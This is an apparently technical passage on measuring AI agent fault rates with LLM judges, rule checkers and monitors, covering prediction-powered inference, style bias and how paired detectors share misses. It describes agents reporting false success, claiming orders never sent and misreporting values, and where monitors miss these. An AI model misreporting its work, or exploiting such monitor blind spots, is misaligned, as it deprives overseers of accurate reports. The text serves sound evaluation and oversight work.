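estimate = (fault rate in labelled runs) + λ · (flag rate in other runs − flag rate in labelled runs).

With λ = 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0, it doesn't use the judge. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the formulas and proves that even the ordinary version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

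The table applies these formulas, and the one from Lee and colleagues, to 1,000 judged runs and 200 labelled runs, with a true fault rate of 10%. It gives the standard error of the estimated fault rate, in percentage points, for the judge of the curter refund agent and for a much better judge.

| Method | r = 0.70, f = 0.15 | r = 0.95, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.3 | 1.4 |
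| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 | 1.1 |

PPI++ gives the weaker judge a weight of only about 0.25, and the team would do nearly as well by reading 200 random runs without the judge. With the better judge, 200 labels are as informative as almost 700 without a judge. A team should test its judge on a small labelled sample before paying for thousands of verdicts.

PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's tests, but it still overestimated Gemma's lead in the biology comparison. It estimated a lead of 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 23.7, but the true lead was 4.8 points. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises testers to weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula.

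Prediction-powered inference requires labels from a random sample of each version's runs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. If reviewers label mostly flagged runs, the excess in their sample will not match the excess elsewhere. The standard formula is wrong for labels collected this way, though extensions exist that handle them. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows one departure from random sampling. A team can label extra faulty runs to measure recall, provided that the judge behaves the same way on those runs as on other faulty ones.

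Some researchers use the judge only where it is likely to be right. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers trained a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and used those predictions to select comparisons.

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If reviewers read only the refund agent's replies, they will label runs that skipped the eligibility check as correct. The corrected fault rate will then leave out those runs, however many labels the team collects.

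### Testing the detector itself

A tester can measure the effect of style without new human labels by editing runs known to be correct. The edit might shorten the reply or rewrite it in the candidate's tone, but it leaves the tool calls and facts unchanged, so any additional flags are false alarms. If the judge flags 5 of 100 runs before the edit and 15 after it, style alone can explain the whole rise in the curter refund agent's flag rate. Inserting faults into the same runs, as in the paired-discrimination test, shows whether the detector also responds to the fault.

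The edit has to be harmless and realistic. If shortening a reply removes a warning about investment risk, the reply is worse, and a new flag on it may be correct. The edited replies may also differ from the candidate's real style, and then the test measures the wrong effect. The tester can partly check this by comparing the length and typical phrases of the edited replies with those of the candidate's.

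The same kind of check is useful after a team tells a judge to ignore a property. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) told its judges to ignore conversation length, then used regression analysis to check whether they did. Total length had a minimal effect on the rankings, slightly in favour of shorter conversations. But the judges still preferred conversations with longer individual turns, a stronger effect that a check on total length alone would have missed.

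Masking removes a suspected cue instead of changing it. If a classifier's AUROC falls to chance when the tester deletes phrases such as "all set", the classifier depended on them. If the AUROC doesn't change, as in Advani's test, the classifier may still depend on related phrases that the tester didn't delete.

For a trained classifier, the tester should also withhold whole groups of runs from training. The agent's most recent version is the natural group to withhold when checking whether the classifier will work after the next update. Near-copies of a task must also stay together in either the training data or the test data, just as Han kept each template's questions together when calculating margins of error. Han's 8,139 ambiguous test questions came from only 264 templates, so a random split would have put variants of the same template in both sets.

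A second judge is another inexpensive check. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) examined whether quantisation changes how models reason, using Llama 3.3 70B to sort 30,000 answers from five small models into categories. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points, but the kinds of mistake seemed to change. When Llama 3.2 3B was quantised to 4 bits, the share of its wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% to 78%, while the share in which one early error spread through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%.

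The researchers then compared two judges' labels on 600 answers. Overall agreement was 71.3%, but this average concealed large differences.

| Category | Answers | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with complete reasoning | 227 | 90.3% |
| Correct, with missing or unverifiable reasoning | 73 | 82.2% |
| Wrong, skipped necessary steps | 155 | 80.6% |
| Wrong, accepted a false assumption | 85 | 38.8% |
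| Wrong, continued after reaching the right result | 13 | 7.7% |
| Wrong, one early error spread | 36 | 0% |

Oladri and colleagues therefore treat the rise in skipped steps as the firmer finding and the fall in spreading errors as only suggestive. The categories were clear enough for two people to agree on 93% of a separate sample of 300 answers. They disagreed only about whether a correct answer showed enough reasoning. Classifiers trained on the judge's labels also performed poorly on this distinction. The best one, which used word frequencies, reached an F1 score of only 0.53 at identifying correct answers with incomplete reasoning.

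Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. One of the paper's examples of a wrong answer is actually correct: 150 miles as the distance covered in 2.5 hours at 60 miles per hour. Two judges can also share a bias, as Fiedler's did on the biology questions. Ayyagari found a second judge more useful. Ayyagari checked 15 rankings of model pairs suggested by vendors' claims, public leaderboards or personal expectations. Of these, 12 held up every time the main judge repeated its grading, but only 8 held up with every judge that assessed them.

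The tester should calculate the agreement between detectors separately for each version, because an update can change it. Han used two detectors to look for the investment warnings, and their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 depending on which version of the model wrote the text. Both detectors measured a drop in warnings of about 22 points after the training in style, but Han does not treat the rates as accurate measures of compliance, because the detectors' agreement changed with the model. A team can calculate this agreement without human labels. If two detectors agree on the old version's runs but disagree on the new version's, at least one of them is behaving differently, and the team needs labels from the new version to find out which.

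## When detectors complement each other

A second detector can check the first one's labels and also catch faults that the first one misses. The two complement each other if the second catches these faults without raising too many extra false alarms. Many pairs don't complement each other because both detectors miss the same faults.

### What the second detector adds

Write r₁ and r₂ for the two detectors' recall. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that both miss is

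(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

The first detector for the refund agent has a recall of 0.70. If a second detector has a recall of 0.60 and its misses are independent of the first's, both would miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the faults, and at least one would catch the other 88%.

Misses are rarely independent, because some faults are harder to detect than others. Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of all faults, but both always catch the easier half. Each then misses 60% of the harder half. If their misses within that half are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of it, or 18% of all faults. This is twice the 9% expected if misses were independent across all faults. In general, the joint miss rate is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + c, where r₁ and r₂ are the detectors' recalls and c is the covariance of their misses. The covariance is positive when the detectors tend to miss the same faults and negative when each tends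 to catch what the other misses.

A team also has to decide when the pair of detectors should flag a run. The table assumes 1,000 runs with 100 faults, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 for each detector, and independent errors.

| Rule | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| Flag if either fires | 88 | 88 | 50% |
| Flag if both fire | 42 | 2 | 95% |

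Under the "either" rule, the second detector catches 18 more faults and raises 43 more false alarms. It can add catches only among the 30 faults that the first detector missed, but nearly all of its false alarms are ones the first detector did not raise. The more faults the first detector catches, the fewer the second can add.

### Rules and judges on clinical orders

Ghafouri measured how well several detectors work together on agents that operate a simulated health-record system. The tasks come from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks in which an agent looks up laboratory results or orders tests and drugs, plus 15 medication tasks that Ghafouri added. The method was the same as in the support-desk experiment. Of the 193 clean parents, 137 were real runs by two open models and the rest were scripted. Each of the 416 faulty copies contained one inserted error.

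Three kinds of detector graded the runs. The benchmark's own grader compared answers with a reference and applied rules to the orders. A stricter rule checker had access to the full patient record and tested, for example, whether the agent had looked up the required laboratory result before ordering. Six open models served as judges and were shown every step and told to check each one.

| Inserted fault | Copies | Grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
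|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
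| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because it assesses the answer and the orders, and skipping the check changes neither. The rule checker caught all 38, so the two detectors together caught every inserted fault. But the grader requires reference answers, which a team doesn't have for live traffic.

The rule checker and the judges don't need reference answers, and together they caught 97% of the faults (95% interval 95% to 98%). If their misses had been independent, they would have caught 1 − 0.29 × 0.13, or 96%. The two figures are close, but the table shows that the misses depended heavily on the type of fault. For seven of the eight types, either the checker or the majority of judges caught every copy, so every fault that both missed must be a misreported value. The checker missed 18 of these 60 faults and the judges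 missed 39. The 97% figure implies that both missed between 11 and 14 of them. For an agent whose only fault was misreporting values, the combination would catch only about 80%.

In some of these misses, the judge had detected the error. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a faulty run safe, and nine of them mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

The combination's false-alarm rate is less clear. The individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of the clean parents, but Ghafouri gives no rate for the majority or for the combination. The checker flagged none of the clean parents, because a run had to pass the checker to become one, so the combination's rate is the same as the majority's. The six judges' rates add up to 39%, so if a majority means at least four judges, the majority flagged at most 39/4, or about 10%, of the clean parents.

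On ordinary traffic, the checker would also flag some runs that the grader accepts. It flagged nine of 587 unedited agent runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision, which a team might well count as a fault.

### More votes on the same evidence

Adding judges helped much less than adding rules. All six of Ghafouri's judges together reached a paired discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone. Showing the judges the record system's responses as well as the agent's tool calls had a far larger effect, raising their average paired discrimination by 0.39.

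A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one judge makes. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that the five other judges all caught, and the majority caught every one. But the vote lowers the detection rate for faults that most judges miss. The average judge caught 49% of misreported values, while the majority caught only 35%. Independent judges would show a similar drop. If six of them each had a 50% chance of catching a fault, they would produce the four or more flags needed for a majority only 34% of the time.

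Taking repeated votes from one judge helps even less. Mohammadi sampled three verdicts from the step-checking judge, with some randomness, and used the majority. The time per run rose from 10 to 30 seconds, while recall fell from 86% to 84%. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three verdicts had flagged the run. Flagging a run if any verdict did so would have raised recall on invented promises from 16% to 36%, but it would also have raised false alarms from 1% to 2% of clean runs. If 5% of traffic is faulty, that would lower precision from 0.82 to 0.70. Mohammadi thought of this rule only after seeing the votes, so the gain in recall may be overestimated.

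Judges from different developers may make more varied mistakes. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three judges on 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems, after replacing one step in each with an illogical one. GPT-4.1 rejected 82.7% of the illogical steps, o4-mini 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 94.7%. Mittal and Arike describe the overlap between the judges' misses as low and suggest that combining judges could raise detection above 98%, but they did not test a combination.

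The published counts allow a partial check of the projection, which is plausible as a claim about recall. All three judges rejected the same 79.8% of the illogical steps. GPT-4.1 missed 78 steps, and both other judges caught 40 of them. But o4-mini missed 36, and both other judges caught only 4 of those, so the overlap in misses is not low for every judge. The counts also imply that o4-mini and DeepSeek had 9 misses in common. Flagging every step that either of them rejected would therefore have caught 98.0% of the illogical steps, and adding GPT-4.1 could have raised this to as much as 100%.

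Recall does not count false alarms. DeepSeek also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, and o4-mini rejected 10.4%. If those errors were independent, the "either" rule would reject 37% of correct steps. Recall minus false-alarm rate would then be 0.61 for the pair, compared with 0.82 for o4-mini alone. If these results on single steps of mathematics carried over to agent runs, a team comparing two versions of an agent would do better with o4-mini alone.

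### Different methods that still overlap

A rule checker and a judge don't always complement each other, though they did on clinical orders. At the support desk, Mohammadi's rule checker caught 67% of the faults and the step-checking judge caught 86%. The results for each fault type show that together they caught 259 of 300 faults (86%), only two more faults than the judge caught alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught 95%. The judge already caught nearly everything the rules covered, and all 41 faults that both missed were invented promises.

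Sometimes the second detector makes different mistakes but is too weak to help much. To detect false success, Advani combined the suspicion scores of a word-frequency classifier and a judge. The scores correlated at 0.41, and each method caught some faults the other missed. A weighted average (75% and 25%) raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

A simple model suggests that no weighting could have gained much more. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve of the same width for faulty and fault-free runs, and the two curves are d standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the best combination of two uncorrelated detectors has

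d = √(d₁² + d₂²).

The classifier's AUROC of 0.834 corresponds to d₁ = 1.37. The best judge in Advani's tests had an AUROC of 0.64, which corresponds to d₂ = 0.51. If the two are completely uncorrelated, combining them gives d = 1.46 and an AUROC of 0.85. Advani's gain is about that large, but with only a few hundred runs, chance may account for part of it.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* added up three signals: distance in text, distance in activations and whether a tool call had returned an error. Activations are internal to the model, so this combination is not purely output-based. On the 165 SILENT-Bench runs with GPT-4o as the customer, the sum reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.857 for text alone. These figures are slightly inflated because the reference included the successful runs being scored. Using labels to choose the weights raised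 the AUROC only to 0.862.

The tiny gain is surprising because the detectors often disagreed. When each was set to flag 10% of successful runs, 62 of the 144 failures were caught by both detectors and 36 by neither. The text detector alone caught another 28, mostly short, distinctively worded hand-offs to a human. The activation detector alone caught the other 18, including one in which the agent made a well-formed request to change an order but had made up the order number.

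Flagging a run when either detector fired would have caught 108 failures, or 75%, and flagged between 10% and 20% of the successful runs. But the text detector alone catches 78.5% of the failures if its threshold is loosened to flag 20% of successful runs. A single detector can always catch more failures by raising more false alarms, so the 18 extra failures caught by adding the second detector overstate its usefulness. A team should compare the pair with the better detector at the same false-alarm rate.

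### A cheap detector that calls a judge

A team can also save money by using detectors in stages, with a cheap detector scoring every run and the judge scoring only the suspicious ones. If the first detector flags a share q₁ of the runs, the average cost per run falls from c₂, the cost of a judge call, to c₁ + q₁c₂, where c₁ is the cost of running the first detector. With Advani's figures, the classifier would take about one second to score 1,000 runs. Judging the 100 most suspicious would take another 400 seconds, compared with 4,000 seconds to judge all 1,000.

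*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested this staged design with a monitor that scores each step in about 0.2 milliseconds. The monitor learns what healthy runs look like from the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words, and data such as which tool the agent called. In a simulation, the system recovered 83% of the detections that a judge would make if it assessed every step (82% on average over five repetitions), using 8% of the judge calls.

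The result depended on assuming that the judge had a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from agent runs. Its recall was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.65, and its false-alarm rate was 0.05. With these values in the simulation, the staged system still saved over 90% of the judge calls but recovered only 43% of the detections. The simulation also generated the monitor's inputs without running a language model, so neither percentage is an estimate for a deployed agent.

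If a run needs the judge's confirmation before anyone looks at it, the stages form a "both" rule, and the system's recall is r₁ multiplied by the judge's recall on the faulty runs it receives. In Dubey's measurements on real agents, the monitor caught every case of corrupted content from a tool, but the judge caught only 18%. Requiring the judge's confirmation would therefore discard most of the corrupted-content cases the monitor had found. The judge did catch all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, so it is valuable as a second detector even though it is a poor filter for the monitor's results.

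Advani's detectors would have the same problem. About 50 of the classifier's 100 flagged runs are false successes. A judge with Sonnet 4.5's recall of 13% would confirm only six or seven of them if its errors were independent of the classifier's. People could instead review all 100 runs, or the judge could rank them without discarding any.

### Why some pairs miss different faults

The table compares how much several pairs of detectors caught under the "either" rule with how much they would have caught if their misses were independent. Most of the observed figures follow from published counts. The second-to-last row comes from 1,002 runs in which Dubey inserted a failure and compared two monitors. One monitor predicts each step from the steps before it, and the other measures how far a step is from healthy steps.

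| Setting and detectors | Recall of each | Either, if independent | Either, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical orders: rule checker, majority of judges | 71%, 87% | 96% | 97% |
| Support desk: rule checker, step-checking judge | 67%, 86% | 95% | 86% |
| SILENT-Bench: text, activations | 63%, 56% | 83% | 75% |
| Inserted failures: step prediction, distance from healthy steps | 64%, 43% | 80% | 70% |
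| Mathematics: o4-mini, GPT-4.1 | 92%, 83% | 99% | 93–95% |

The clinical pair is the only one whose number of shared misses matched what independent errors would produce. Its rules and judges check different things. The rules compare the agent's actions with fixed requirements and the patient record, while the judges can catch a wrong code that no rule mentions. Dubey's two monitors use different mathematics, but both learn from the same healthy runs and the same measurements, and they share many misses. The two OpenAI judges received the same prompts and missed at least 23 of the same steps, compared with about 6 if their errors had been independent.

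In another of Dubey's experiments, adding a second rule caught many more failures without a judge or a trained monitor. The first rule recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received. The second checks that the agent made every required call. In 120 new runs, after Dubey had finalized both rules, the first alone caught 54% of the failures and the two together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. An agent can add up its figures correctly after failing to fetch one of them, so the second rule catches faults that the first can't detect.

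Detectors can also differ in what they learned from. For example, one may be a classifier trained on false successes and another a judge that was given no labeled examples. It also helps if different confounders affect them. When the simulated customer changed in SILENT-Bench, the text detector fell almost to chance but the activation detector did not, so a team using both would still have had one that worked. These differences make it possible for two detectors to miss different failures, but the second still has to catch failures that the first one misses, which the support-desk rules and Advani's judge mostly did not.

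A team can choose the second detector by listing the faults that the first one missed and asking what information would have revealed them. For the invented promises in Mohammadi's study, the natural second detector would check each statement in the reply against the tool results, though Mohammadi did not test such a check.

### Agreement and disagreement about an update

When comparing two versions, a team should keep each detector's flags separate. Suppose a rule flags every refund without an eligibility check and nothing else. The judge from the refund example has a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which rises to 0.15 when the replies get curter. The table gives the expected flags per 1,000 runs.

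| Version | Both flag | Only the rule flags | Only the judge flags | Judge's flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 30 | 45 | 11.5% |
| Twice as many skipped checks | 140 | 60 | 40 | 18.0% |
| Same faults, curter replies | 70 | 30 | 135 | 20.5% |

The team would again be misled if it looked only at the judge's flag rate, but the other columns distinguish the two updates. When the agent skips more checks, twice as many runs are flagged by both detectors. When only the style changes, the entire increase is in runs that only the judge flags.

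The judge may still be right when it disagrees with the rule in this way. If the update had caused the agent to make false promises, a judge that could detect them would also flag more runs while the rule did not, because the rule doesn't read the reply. The counts show which runs to read, and a person who reads 20 of the new judge-only flags should be able to tell whether the replies are just curt or contain false promises.

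A single combined flag can hide whether the agent's style changed or its fault rate rose. Suppose the curter style affects only the first of the two detectors from the start of this section, which have recalls of 0.70 and 0.60. Under the "either" rule, the style change raises the flag rate by 8.6 points, more than the 7.8 points from a doubling of the fault rate. Under the "both" rule, the style change adds only 0.5 points, while the doubling adds 4.2. The "both" rule is therefore better for deciding whether this update made the agent worse, even though it misses more than half of the faults in single runs.

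That protection disappears if both detectors respond to the style. Two judges that mark down curt replies will tend to flag the same runs, and their agreement will look like confirmation, as it could have with Fiedler's two judges. A rise in both detectors is strong evidence of a regression only if no single change in wording, length or customer could have caused both rises.

The same caution applies when multiple detectors show no change. If the support agent began to invent promises, the flag rates of Mohammadi's rule checker and step-checking judge would both barely change.
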